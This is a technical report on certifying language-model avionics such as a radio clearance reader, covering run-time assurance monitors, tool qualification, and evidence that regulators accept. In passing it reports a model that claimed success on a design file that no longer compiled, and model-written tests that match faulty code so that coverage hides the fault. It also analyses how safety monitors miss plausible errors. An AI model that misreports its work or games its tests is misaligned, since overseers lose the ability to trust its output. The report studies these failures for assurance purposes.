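| Forbid it before the draw | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Block it after the draw | 84.4% | 11.4% | 0% | 4.2% |
| Block it and draw again | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |

Forbidding 340 gives more correct answers, but also slightly more answers of 250, which looks plausible. Rejecting 340 and sampling again has the same effect, so a design that retries until an output passes is less cautious than it seems. A designer might still prefer to forbid 340 on these figures. The danger arises when no permitted answer fits the call, for example when the level is given in metres. The program then forces the model to choose a flight level anyway, and the pilot has no sign that anything went wrong. At the least, the permitted answers should include "not understood".

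### Run-time assurance

Methods for supervising an untrusted component long predate language models. According to *GURU* (2026), Sha described the Simplex architecture in 2001. In this architecture, a decision module switches from an unverified, high-performance component to a simpler verified one when the system nears the edge of its safe range. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, proposes passing every action of a large model through a similar supervisory boundary before it affects the physical world.

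In aviation the pattern is known as run-time assurance, and its main standard is F3269, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It offers supervision during operation as an alternative to assurance during design, expressly for functions that may never have the evidence DO-178 requires. The standard was written with uncrewed aircraft in mind, though parts of it may apply to crewed ones. The marked-up edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), defines the parts, which would correspond to the clearance reader roughly as follows:

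| Part in the standard | Its job | In the clearance reader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complex function | Does the work, without conventional assurance | The language model |
| Input manager | Validates data for the other parts | Confirms that audio, altitude and flight plan are valid |
| Safety monitor | Tests whether the complex function is working properly | Applies the rules to the five fields |
| Switch | Selects which output to pass on | Shows the fields or withholds them |
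| Recovery function | Keeps the system in a safe state | Shows "clearance not read" |

Every part except the complex function must meet the assurance level that the safety assessment sets. In the reader, these parts are small conventional programs that the team can trace, test and measure like the altitude alerter. The recovery function is unusually easy because a pilot whose reader goes blank can work from the radio, as pilots do now, whereas if a learned autopilot misbehaves, something else has to fly the aircraft.

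*Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) describes an experiment that shows the method at its best. A language model commanded a drone, and every command had to pass conventional checks that the model couldn't alter. One check was a geofence, which is meant to refuse any command that would take the aircraft across a set boundary. In 62 trials a model issued such a command, and the geofence refused it every time. By the zero-failure formula, 62 successes support an upper limit of only about 5 percent on the failure rate. The geofence's code is stronger evidence than the trials, because a reviewer can read a program that compares a position with a boundary.

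Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) concludes that a learned component in such designs may still contain surprises, but that the architecture prevents them from affecting system safety. That holds if the monitor can recognise every unsafe output, as it can when "unsafe" means crossing a specified line.

EASA is more cautious about relaxing assurance for a supervised component. In its 2024 paper, it says applicants should not reduce the assurance level of items inside a learned component until there is more experience with the technology. That wording doesn't seem to rule out credit for a checker outside the component, but EASA doesn't promise any.

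### What a rule can check

Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, distinguishes syntactic monitoring of language models, which filters forbidden patterns, from semantic monitoring, which enforces the rules of the domain. The clearance reader can use both:

| Rule | Information the checker needs | An error it blocks | An error it passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly five fields, in the right format | The output | A sixth field | Any wrong value |
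| Heading from 1 to 360 | The output | Heading 400 | Heading 190 for 180 |
| The frequency belongs to a nearby control unit | Navigation database | A frequency nobody uses there | The neighbouring unit's frequency |
| A descent leads to a lower level | Present altitude | 340 for 240, from level 300 | 250 for 240 |
| The level agrees with the flight plan | Flight plan | An unplanned level | A planned level that the controller didn't assign |
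| The values are what the controller said | Knowledge of what the controller said | None; no program on board can apply the rule | Not applicable |

Controllers often assign levels that differ from the flight plan, for example to keep two aircraft apart. If the flight-plan rule blocks every such level, it removes the clearances for which a pilot might most want a second opinion. The rule can also let errors through. Suppose the plan has 250, the controller says 240 because of other traffic, and the reader writes 250. The wrong level passes the check, and the pilot may not notice because they were also expecting 250. A mild warning about large differences from the plan would be safer than a block.

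No rule in the table can replace comparing the output with the controller's words, because any program that could do this reliably would be a better clearance reader. The team could add a second learned model as a checker and block the output when the two disagree. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, a small classifier working with a large language model recognised 91 percent of incorrect readbacks, up from 72 percent for the classifier alone. But the researchers created those incorrect readbacks by altering written transcripts, so the experiment did not test either model on audio with static. Two models given the same bad audio may make the same mistake. *GURU* cites a similar finding from nuclear plants, where software faults shared by identical copies are the main concern and diverse designs are the usual defence. A learned checker would also need its own learning assurance, and its weights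 would be as hard to trace as the reader's.

### The risk that remains

Let *e* be the probability that the model writes a wrong level, and *m* the probability that the checker passes a wrong level. The rate of wrong levels that reach the screen is

residual rate = *e* × *m*

If the model is wrong once in 1,000 clearances and the checker misses 1 percent of those errors, the screen shows a wrong level once in 100,000 clearances, which is one-tenth of the reader's limit.

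The calculation is correct only if *m* is accurate for the errors the model actually makes. Suppose nine errors in ten are obvious, such as a heading of 400 or a climb in place of a descent, and the checker misses 0.1 percent of them. The other tenth are plausible, and the checker misses half of them.

| Kind of error | Model's rate | Share missed | Rate on the screen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obvious | 9 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.09 in 100,000 |
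| Plausible | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 5 in 100,000 |
| Total | 10 in 10,000 | 5.1% | about 5 in 100,000 |

The plausible errors, a tenth of the total, account for 98 percent of the wrong levels on the screen. If the team had tested the checker only with obvious planted errors, it would have measured a miss rate of 0.1 percent and claimed a residual error rate of 1 in a million, which is about fifty times too low.

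The real rules may do worse than this. In the example with levels 240, 250 and 340, the checker blocks 340 but passes 250, so it misses 73 percent of the errors. If the model is wrong once in 1,000 clearances, about 7 wrong levels in 10,000 would reach the screen. The limit is 1, so the checker would have to stop 90 percent of the errors. It would probably catch a smaller share of a better model's errors, because training is likely to remove the absurd mistakes before the subtle ones.

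ASTM expects run-time assurance to let a maker upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval, which is one of the method's main attractions. That is reasonable for the drone's geofence, because the fence stops a crossing command whichever model issued it. But the clearance reader's safety still depends on *e* and on the mix of errors, and an update can change both, so the team would have to measure them again for each version.

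### Blocked outputs

A checker that blocks everything never shows a wrong level. The requirements therefore need a limit on blocking too, such as "the reader shall display at least 97 percent of clearances within the ODD". If *f* is the share of correct outputs that the checker blocks by mistake, then

share blocked = *e* (1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*) *f*

With *e* at 1 in 1,000, *m* at 1 percent and *f* at 2 percent, the checker blocks about 2.1 percent of all clearances. At ten clearances an hour, that is about one block every five hours. About 95 percent of the blocked clearances are correct. Clearances withheld because of the ODD detector add to the total.

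This would be tolerable if the blocks were spread evenly, but they will tend to cluster. When static covers a frequency, the readers of every aircraft on it may go blank in the same minute. Pilots who then ask the controller to repeat their clearances add calls to a channel that is already hard to use. An availability requirement should therefore set separate limits for the harder parts of the ODD, as the failure-rate requirement does.

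False alarms also change how people treat the true ones. Under the 2017 edition of ASTM's standard, makers were to keep nuisance triggers to a minimum because they undermine users' confidence. Deng and colleagues describe the same trade-off in HAAWAII, a European project that monitored readbacks in Icelandic airspace. Wider detection brought more false alarms. Loosening a rule can reduce *f*, but it usually raises *m*.

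### The pilot as checker

The pilot heard the call, so unlike the programs, she can judge whether a value on the screen is what the controller said. The reader's limit of 1 wrong level in 10,000 clearances assumes that she misses only 1 wrong level in 100. If she misses 1 in 10, undetected errors occur at ten times the tolerable rate.

Little direct evidence supports a miss rate of one in a hundred. Chung cites a comparison by Pilmannová in which people judged readbacks correctly 95.6 percent of the time and an automated system 59.9 percent. If people missed 4.4 percent of wrong levels, the hourly rate would be more than four times the tolerable one. Accuracy is only a rough guide to misses, because it also counts the correct readbacks that people accepted. People in a test of error detection also know there are errors to find, so they may miss fewer than they would at work.

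Pilots in flight seldom have that advantage. If 5 clearances in 100,000 show a wrong level, a pilot will confirm about 20,000 clearances for each wrong one. At 800 flying hours a year, that is one wrong level every two and a half years. Few people keep comparing carefully after so many correct answers. Psychologists call the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of one's own checks *automation bias*. In a simulator study published in 1998, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues found it in professional pilots, who missed some automation errors even though other instruments showed them. Some of the pilots also remembered seeing cues that weren't there. With the clearance reader, a pilot who half-heard the level through static may likewise read 250 and remember hearing it.

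ASTM's standard allows a person to act as the complex function or the recovery function, but its scope statement doesn't mention a person as the safety monitor, which is the role the confirm button gives the pilot. An applicant who relies on the pilot in that role should measure in a simulator how often the pilot misses errors. The errors should be rare and plausible, the workload should be normal, and the pilot should already have seen enough correct clearances to trust the screen.

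The readback is one more barrier. The pilot repeats the clearance to the controller, who knows what it was meant to be. If she reads the level from the screen, the controller may catch the reader's error. Deng and colleagues note that this safeguard depends entirely on human attention and memory, which become less reliable in dense traffic. Safety assessors also can't count the readback twice, because it already protects against the pilot's own mishearing, and a reader that introduces new errors uses up some of that protection.

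The design can make the pilot's check more independent. She could set the level she heard before the reader shows its own, and the program could alert her if the two differ. A wrong level would then pass only if she and the model made the same mistake, which static could still cause. A playback button, like the one Collins plans, would let her settle a disagreement from the recording instead of from memory. But she would have to enter every value herself, so the reader would save her no work and would only check what she heard.

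## Using a sampled model as a development tool

The clearance reader runs on the aircraft and generates a new answer for every radio call. A team can also use a language model on the ground to write the altitude alerter's code, or the tests for that code. The model still samples its output, but the team saves the result to a file, and assessors examine that fixed text. A human programmer wouldn't write the same function twice in identical words either, and DO-178C has never required it.

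Whether the team must also produce evidence about the model depends on the rules for tools.

### When a tool needs qualification

A team qualifies a development or verification tool to show that it can rely on the tool where nobody otherwise fully checks its output. The rules are in DO-330, *Software Tool Qualification Considerations*, which RTCA published alongside DO-178C. FAA's *Order 8110.49* (2003), written for the earlier DO-178B, requires qualification only if three conditions hold: the tool could insert an error into the airborne software or fail to detect one, no other activity will verify its output, and the team uses that output to meet or replace an objective.

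A compiler usually doesn't need to be qualified. It could insert an error, but the team tests the executable code it produces, as the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) explains.

In September 2026, the European regulator EASA applied the same principle to AI in a paper for the Asia-Pacific directors of civil aviation. EASA (2026) wrote that tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification". Where people rely on an output without such verification, EASA wants the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk. The paper is a contribution to discussion and sets no rule, but it gives a team that uses a language model a clear aim of verifying everything the model writes.

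If the team can't do that, three criteria classify the tool by the effect an error in it could have. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains them with examples. The criterion and the software's assurance level determine the tool qualification level, from TQL-1 (the most demanding) to TQL-5. The examples below are invented.

| Criterion | Effect of an error in the tool | Example with a language model | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
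| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Puts an error into the airborne software | Writes code that nobody verifies | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2 | Misses an error, and the team has dropped other checks because of the tool | Reviews code, so the team also omits some tests | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3 | Misses an error in the item it checks | Checks code against a coding standard | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

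TQL-1 has 76 objectives and TQL-5 has 14. At TQL-1, the tool's developers need requirements, design, reviews and structural coverage much like those for level A software. Qualifying a language model to write unverified level A code would therefore be about as hard as certifying the model itself as level A airborne software. Even TQL-4 calls for requirements that describe all the tool's functions, according to Pothon. Nobody could write such requirements for a general-purpose language model, because it can do so many things besides write code.

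TQL-5 looks easier to meet because it treats the tool as a black box. The team states what it needs from the tool and shows that the tool does it. A model used to flag source lines with no parent requirement can't be expected to find every one, so the team would need to agree on a tolerable miss rate with the regulator. By the zero-failure formula, flagging all of 300 representative planted lines would support a limit of 1 miss in 100.

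A new version of the model would need new evidence. EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017) already calls for an impact analysis and renewed verification after a change to a checking tool qualified under DO-178B.

### The rule that only deterministic tools qualify

DO-178B allowed qualification only for deterministic tools. On a strict reading, the same input must always give the same output, which excludes a sampled model. In 2003, the FAA called this reading "often too restrictive" and preferred to ask whether a team can establish that the output is correct. A tool whose output varies could still count as deterministic if "all possible variations of the output from some given input are correct". The FAA's example was a drawing tool that stores diagrams in tables. The user can't control the order of the rows, but every order represents the same diagram.

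This reading helps a sampled model less than it seems to. The same prompt can produce correct functions with different variable names, but it can also produce wrong functions, so the team can't show in advance that every output will be correct. The team can verify the output it receives, but if it does so fully, the model needs no qualification and the rule about determinism doesn't apply.

The FAA also kept the strict reading for any tool that affects the final executable image, the program loaded into the aircraft. A team can still produce that image repeatably if it saves the source code the model wrote and compiles it normally. A build process that regenerated the code with the model each time would not be repeatable unless the team used the replay methods described earlier. With those methods, a sampled model could pass even the strict test, but it might still write the same incorrect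 function every time.

The 2018 edition of the FAA's order, *Software Approval Guidelines*, no longer contains the chapter on tools. The agency deleted it along with eleven others, whose topics it had moved to other documents or dropped. An applicant can still use the chapter's 2003 reasoning but would have to persuade the regulator to accept it.

### One function from requirement to coverage

Suppose the team gives a model this low-level requirement for the alerter: every 100 milliseconds, set the alert to true if the altitude is valid and the difference exceeds 300 feet, or if the crew is pressing the test button, and to false otherwise. The model writes:

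```
bool alert_needed(const State *s)
{
    if (s->gear_down) return false;
    return (s->valid && s->difference > 300.0f) || s->button;
}
```

The second `return` line is correct. The line about the landing gear adds behaviour that is not in any requirement. Some real alerters go silent once the gear is down, because a landing aircraft is supposed to leave its selected altitude, and the model may have learned the pattern from their code. Here the behaviour is unintended, and it also disables the test button.

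The team begins with its coding standard. An automatic analyser would object to this function because it has two exits, which breaks a rule in MISRA C++:2008, a widely used set of rules for critical software. Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, asked five free chatbots for short checksum programs that complied fully with this standard. None did:

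| Chatbot | Lines of code | Violations | Did it build? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | 60 | 13 | No, 2 errors |
| ChatGPT | 69 | 18 | Yes |
| Copilot | 68 | 25 | Yes, with warnings |
| Gemini | 65 | 32 | Yes |
| Meta AI | 52 | 67 | Yes, with warnings |

These models are now old, and one program from each is a tiny sample. The counts also overstate the problem, since 12 of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from one line of test data. For certification, it matters more that an ordinary analyser found the violations automatically. ChatGPT also corrected one of them when Umer pointed it out.

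Next, a reviewer compares the function with the requirement and finds that the landing-gear line has no parent requirement. The team can delete the line or, if it decides that silence during landing is a good idea, write a derived requirement and send it to the safety assessors.

If the reviewer overlooks the line, the team can still catch it in testing. Four tests written from the requirement achieve MC/DC for the decision in the second `return` line, as they did for the same decision earlier. None of them lowers the landing gear, so `return false` never runs. Even statement coverage, which applies at level C and above, would reveal the gap.

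The regime therefore applies to this function unchanged. The learned model stays on the ground, so its difficulties don't carry over to the function. Like a programmer's education, the model's weights need no trace links. The team has four readable lines to trace and test.

### When the model also writes the tests

That result depended on someone writing the tests from the requirement. If the model wrote them instead, with its own code in view, it could find the landing-gear line and add a test that expects no alert with the gear down and a difference of 400 feet. The test would pass and coverage would reach 100 percent, so the coverage report would no longer point to the fault, which would still be in the code.

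In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how writing code before tests affects the tests' ability to catch faults. They had five models, mostly small ones, solve Python tasks and kept only the wrong solutions whose faults were hardest to detect. Tests that the models wrote after the faulty code caught about 14 percent of the faults, while tests written independently caught 25 percent. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

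In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only 2.98 percent of the tests that models wrote from faulty code failed on that code and passed on the corrected version. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) reports that the coverage of such tests correlates only weakly with whether they find the fault. A team that lets a model fill coverage gaps by reading the code can therefore meet the coverage objective but lose most of its value.

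Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, studied a stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services and tests for them, five times each. All fifteen programs were correct. The researchers then measured how many of 46 deliberately planted faults each set of tests could detect:

| Who wrote the tests | What the test writer had | Faults detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model that wrote the program | Its own program and conversation | 85.1% |
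| Same model, new conversation | Specification only | 90.6% |
| Same model, new conversation | Specification and program | 93.7% |
| Same model, new conversation | Specification first, program later | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Specification first, program later | 85.1% |

Starting a new conversation cut the share of missed faults from about 15 percent to under 5. The comparison was tied on 34 of the 46 faults, and the new conversation did better on 11 of the other 12. Access to the program did no harm here, presumably because the program was correct. GPT-5.5 did poorly, but this doesn't show that a second supplier is useless, because the study compared only one pair of models and they may differ in skill.

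The experiment also can't show whether two conversations with the same model would misread a requirement in the same way, because the model never misread one. This matters for the independent checks at levels A and B, because a new conversation lacks the earlier context but uses the same weights. For those levels, a cautious team would have a person write the expected results from the requirements, or at least approve them before any code exists.

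### More code than people can review

Sion and April argue that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code that models produce. They don't measure this, but if a model writes 30,000 lines in a day, a careful reviewer reading 150 lines an hour would need 200 hours, or five working weeks, to review them.

A hurried reviewer will start to skim, especially when the code is usually good. If only one function in 200 is faulty, the reviewer rightly approves 199 for each one that should be rejected, much like the pilot who confirms thousands of correct clearances. Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, warn that engineers who rely on generated material may also lose the knowledge they need to judge it.

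Once review becomes a formality, nobody has fully verified the output, so the model becomes a criterion 1 tool and needs a qualification it can't realistically get. This is less of a problem at level D, because the regime has no verification objectives for level D source code.

Sion and April propose that people approve a list of what the team must demonstrate before release, then examine the evidence instead of the code. That may be sensible for business software, but DO-178C has its own objectives for source code above level D, so an applicant would have to argue that the new evidence serves the same purpose. A simpler policy is to generate code only as fast as people can review it. The team could also plant faults in the review material and record how many the reviewers find.

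### Plausible trace links

A model can also produce the trace links. It might link the landing-gear line to the words "and to false otherwise" in the requirement, which looks reasonable because the line does set the alert to false. But the link is wrong, and it hides an orphan line that a missing link would have exposed.

The closest measurement comes from the automotive supplier DENSO. In *Workflow-Level Design Principles for Trustworthy GenAI in Automotive System Engineering*, Cheng, Liao and colleagues (2026) used language models to compare two editions of a public process standard, each over 100 pages long. For every section of the new edition, the models had to find the matching sections of the old one. A model given the whole job in one prompt missed many matches. Three models working section by section, with their answers combined, found 79 percent of the true matches (a recall of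 0.79). A conventional program then compared the words in the sections and removed suspicious matches. This lowered recall slightly but raised precision to 0.87, meaning that 87 percent of the remaining matches were correct.

If a trace with 1,000 true links had the same error rates, it would be missing at least 210 of them and contain nearly 120 false ones. These numbers are only a rough guide, because matching sections is a different task from tracing code and the models were fairly small open ones. Comparing words would tend to miss the most dangerous errors, because a plausible wrong link usually shares words with the right one.

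In the same project, Cheng and colleagues also found a syntax error in a design description that a model had updated. The intermediate checks had passed and the model had reported success, but the final file had "." where it needed "::" and no longer compiled. They now keep the last version that passed every check and return to it after such a failure. The compiler caught this error, but it can't detect a wrong trace link.

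Tests can catch some of these links. If the landing-gear line implemented the requirement, removing the line should make one of the requirement's tests fail. All the tests still pass without it, so the link is suspect. This check works only if the tests came from the requirement and not from the line.

### Code that comes with a proof

Reviewing would be much easier if the model supplied a proof that a small, trusted program could check. For example, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct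 the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Certifying the proof didn't require qualifying Claude or having anyone read all 17 million lines.

Aircraft makers could use the same division of labour. DO-178C has a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, and DO-330 covers the use of a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one, as Pothon notes in *Dissimilar tools*. The model that writes the function and its proof would need no qualification for what the proof covers, but the checker would need to be qualified at TQL-4 or TQL-5. This is realistic, as NASA's *Formal Assurance Certifiable Tooling Formal Assurance Certifiable Tooling Strategy Final Report* describes a simulated DO-330 qualification of two existing sets of formal-methods tools.

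But a checker can't determine whether the statement proved was the one the team wanted. Suppose the model turns the alerter's requirement into this property:

alert → (valid and difference > 300) or button

It means that whenever the alert sounds, there is a proper reason for it. The function with the landing-gear line satisfies this property, because the extra line only ever silences the alert. A function consisting of nothing but `return false` satisfies it too. The requirement also says that the alert must sound whenever there is a reason, so the arrow has to run both ways:

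alert ↔ (valid and difference > 300) or button

A person who knows a requirement can compare it with one line of logic far more easily than with a long program, so proving that the program satisfies that line saves work. A verifier can only check the property it receives, so the translation of the requirement into logic deserves the closest review, particularly when a model does it. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a setup in which models received requirements in ordinary language and the matching C code for flight-software components, such as a monitor for triplicated signals, and the verifier ESBMC did the checking.

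A proof about source code also leaves out the compiler and the target computer, so the team still needs tests on the aircraft's hardware.

### Qualifying the training software

The clearance reader's weights also come from a tool, the training software. Because the weights become part of the airborne software, the training software is a criterion 1 tool. Nobody can verify the weights one by one, so on a straightforward reading the training software needs TQL-3 if the reader is at level C, or TQL-4 if it is at level D.

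Qualifying the training software could reveal faults, such as silently discarding recordings longer than ten seconds or attaching each label to the wrong recording after a restart. Evidence that the software uses the declared data and settings correctly would strengthen the link from data to weights, which replaces the low-level requirements in learning assurance. However, qualification would be costly because training software depends on numerical libraries, GPU compilers and drivers. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1009 Qualification of Tools Used to Develop or Verify a Software Tool* (2017) extends the need for qualification to tools used to develop or verify a TQL-1 to TQL-4 tool where nobody verifies their output.

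The larger problem is that qualifying the training software would not guarantee a correct model. A qualified code generator turns a design diagram into source code. The diagram specifies what the software must do, and reviewers can check it, so if the generator preserves its meaning, a correct diagram gives correct code. The input to training is a set of recordings, which don't specify how the reader must handle a clearance it has never processed. Even with flawless training software, the reader would still learn the preference for flight level 240 on Northair flights, because the preference is in the data. EASA likewise holds that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process".

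An applicant might argue that the trainer, like a compiler, needs no qualification because the team tests its output. The argument is weaker for a trainer, because tests of compiled code build on source code that people have already reviewed. It still has some force for a failure-rate requirement, because if the reader makes no errors on a random sample of 30,000 clearances, that result bounds its failure rate whatever the cause of failure, including faults in the training software.

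In that case, the program that scores the test matters more than the one that trains the model. If it counts wrong levels as correct, the bound is worthless. Sion and April found a fault in their own test program, which ran certain tests incorrectly, so those tests failed on every program. This accounted for 282 of the 323 tests they had classed as invalid. They found the cause after the model whose code was under test generated an objection. The opposite error in a scoring program would be to make an inaccurate reader look accurate. The scoring program can only fail to detect an error, so it falls under criterion 3 and needs TQL-5. It may be a few hundred lines of ordinary code that compare two flight levels, and a team can qualify it with the methods it already has.

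## How regulators accept a different kind of evidence

A team that wants to offer 30,000 error-free clearances in place of trace links should get the regulator's agreement before it records the first one. The law allows such an agreement because the binding rules for aircraft contain little about software. They require equipment to perform its intended function and dangerous failures to be rare enough, and DO-178C is only one accepted way of showing this. On an industry panel described in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), Jon Damush, head of the avionics maker uAvionix, called the phrase "in a manner acceptable to the Administrator" in the American rules a "skeleton key". The phrase allows the FAA to accept other demonstrations of safety.

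### Issue papers and special conditions

In the United States, an applicant with a novel design settles open questions with the FAA in an *issue paper*, which sets out the problem, both sides' positions and the conclusion. The two sides often use it to agree on a means of compliance that the published guidance doesn't contain, which changes the evidence but leaves the rule as it is. For the clearance reader, the rule on tolerable failures would still apply, but the FAA might accept a random sample of real clearances and a simulator study of how many wrong levels pilots miss as evidence of compliance.

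A *special condition* changes the rule itself for one product. Regulators issue one when a design has a feature they did not foresee when they wrote the existing rules. A hypothetical condition might require text-generating equipment to tell the crew when it could not interpret its input. EASA records both special conditions and agreed means of compliance in *certification review items*. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA has used this procedure for the first AI applications from several manufacturers, taking the objectives from its concept papers.

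A product still needs certification after the regulator and the applicant agree on evidence. Daedalean, a company that develops neural networks for landing guidance, dates an FAA issue paper and an EASA certification review item on such networks to April 2022, with certification of a specific application still the next step in its timeline. These agreements are also of limited help to later applicants, because the FAA doesn't normally publish issue papers, which can contain company secrets.

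### The Collins cruise-level network

Collins Aerospace obtained such an agreement for its Recommended Cruise Level function, a small network that suggests a cruising level to the pilot. The company deliberately chose an easy case. Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at Collins, told the panel that the function was not a new capability and that the goal was to test the certification path. The network only gives advice, which the pilot can ignore, so it was classed at level D.

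Collins began with a white paper. The table sets its contents beside what the clearance reader's team would have to supply.

| What Collins described | Equivalent for the clearance reader | What makes it harder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The network's design, intended use and ODD | The same, with an ODD for radio speech | Accent and wording have no agreed scale |
| The data sets, how Collins collected and curated them, and the training procedure | The same for the clearance recordings and for any purchased language model | The supplier may keep its data secret |
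| Test results for accuracy, reliability and the criteria for an advisory function | The rate of wrong levels, with an acceptance rule and a confidence limit | People must transcribe every test recording |

The work with the FAA took more than a year and ended with an approved issue paper that allows this kind of evidence for the network. The issue paper applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum standards for types of equipment.

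The FAA held the network to the same standard as conventional software with the same effect on safety, and did not lower its assurance level for being only one part of a larger program. A maker might argue that the network should be level E, which has no objectives, because ordinary code around it can reject absurd recommendations.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, conclude that applicants can certify novel machine-learning algorithms under existing processes if they supply enough data. The case supports that conclusion for level D, where Collins did not have to find a substitute for low-level requirements or structural coverage, the hardest evidence to produce for learned models. An applicant at level C would need substitutes, and the Collins agreement gives little idea of what the FAA would accept.

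The network is learned, but its output is neither open-ended nor sampled. It returns a recommended level, and Collins freezes the network after training. Ford described the behavior as "Same input, same output every time." Collins could also get correct answers for its tests from the conventional algorithm that the network replaces. If that algorithm takes one second per case, a thousand computers on the ground can produce 3 million correct answers in 50 minutes. By the zero-failure formula, that many test cases would support a limit of 1 error in a million. The clearance reader's team needs people to transcribe 30,000 recordings to support a limit of 1 in 10,000.

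### Judging the model or the way it was made

The FAA and EASA both want evidence about the data and the finished model, but they emphasise different parts of it. EASA started with a roadmap in 2020 and then wrote general objectives that cover a model from data collection through training to installation on the aircraft's computer. The FAA began a year or two later and prefers to learn from individual projects such as Collins's. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is uneasy about ED-324, the draft industry standard, because it focuses more on the development process than on the model installed in the aircraft.

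In meetings with industry, the FAA listed six characteristics of a delivered model. It expects applicants to write requirements for each and to show that the model meets them. The last column applies each characteristic to the clearance reader.

| Characteristic | What the FAA means by it | For the clearance reader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data | Share of levels that match the transcript |
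| Behaviour | Output for inputs inside the ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Five fields inside, "clearance not read" outside |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of error in use | At most 1 wrong level in 10,000 |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | 95 percent confidence in that limit |
| Sensitivity | Change in the output when the input changes slightly | Effect of added static |
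| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Recordings from every part of the ODD |

Sensitivity needs the most rethinking for a sampled model. With Collins's network, a tester can change the input slightly and see how far the recommended level moves. The clearance reader at *T* = 1 may change its answer when the input hasn't changed at all, so the tester has to compare probabilities instead of answers. With *p*(*y*) for the probability of level *y* before the disturbance and *p*′(*y*) for the probability after it, one suitable measure is

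sensitivity = ½ Σ |*p*(*y*) − *p*′(*y*)|

In the earlier example, heavy static lowered the probability of 240 from 0.844 to 0.42, and raised that of 250 from 0.114 to 0.50 and that of 340 from 0.042 to 0.08. The sensitivity is 0.42, meaning static shifted 42 percentage points of probability from the correct level to wrong ones. An applicant could set a limit on the sensitivity and trace tests to that limit in the ordinary way.

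The FAA's definition of unintended behaviour is more of a problem because it covers only what a model does with inputs from outside its ODD. The reader's learned preference for flight level 240 on Northair flights affects ordinary clearances inside the ODD, so under this definition it is intended behaviour that contains errors. Those errors would raise the measured error rate if the test set included enough Northair flights with other levels. If it didn't, the definition would give no one a reason to look for the cause.

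EASA's approach gives a reviewer a better chance of noticing that most Northair recordings came from one control centre, because the developer has to document the source of each data set. But a well-documented process can still produce a bad model. EASA's approach also suits purchased language models poorly, since the buyer usually can't document how the supplier trained them. The FAA's emphasis on the delivered model is more practical for these models, as long as testing can demonstrate the required failure rate, which is not realistic at level A.

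AIA, the trade association of the US aerospace industry, wants regulators to go further in the FAA's direction. It argues that regulators should evaluate AI by its role in the overall system and should not hold it to higher safety requirements than a conventional system with the same risk. That seems fair if "requirements" means the tolerable failure rate, but having the same requirements would not help a level C applicant if the word means DO-178C objectives, because a learned model can't meet all of them.

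For now, a company that sells in both markets may have to prepare both kinds of evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the duplicated cost could make the technology uneconomic.

### What the European drafts and ED-324 cover

EASA classifies AI systems by how autonomous they are, on a scale separate from the assurance levels. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention. The clearance reader would be Level 1 because the pilot confirms every value, but its assurance level could still be C or D.

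ED-324, which the American engineering society SAE will publish as ARP6983, is the standard most likely to take on DO-178C's role for learned components. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, the first issue covers models that are trained by supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the right answer, and that no longer learn once they are in service. Applicants can use it up to level C, but there is no agreement yet on guidance for levels A and B.

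The presentation does not mention generative models, so whether they are in scope depends on how the developer trained them. A clearance reader trained from scratch on transcribed recordings would seem to qualify, even if it sampled its answer token by token. A reader built on a general language model probably would not, because such a model first learns to predict the next token in unlabelled text, and its developer usually adjusts it afterwards with reinforcement learning, which the committee has left for a second issue.

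According to the presentation, the committee treats a deployed model as either correct and qualified, possibly with some open problem reports, or incorrect and not qualified. For a model with a permitted error rate, "correct" must presumably mean staying within that rate. The first issue also leaves out human factors, although the reader's permitted error rate depends on how often the pilot misses a wrong level.

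In August 2025 the committee was still working through about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot. It planned to publish ED-324 in June 2026, but in October 2026 its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. Supporting information and use cases should follow in mid-2027. EUROCAE writes there that AI, unlike other avionics software, has "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". That is true of a sampled model but not of a frozen network like Collins's, which is the kind the first issue clearly covers.

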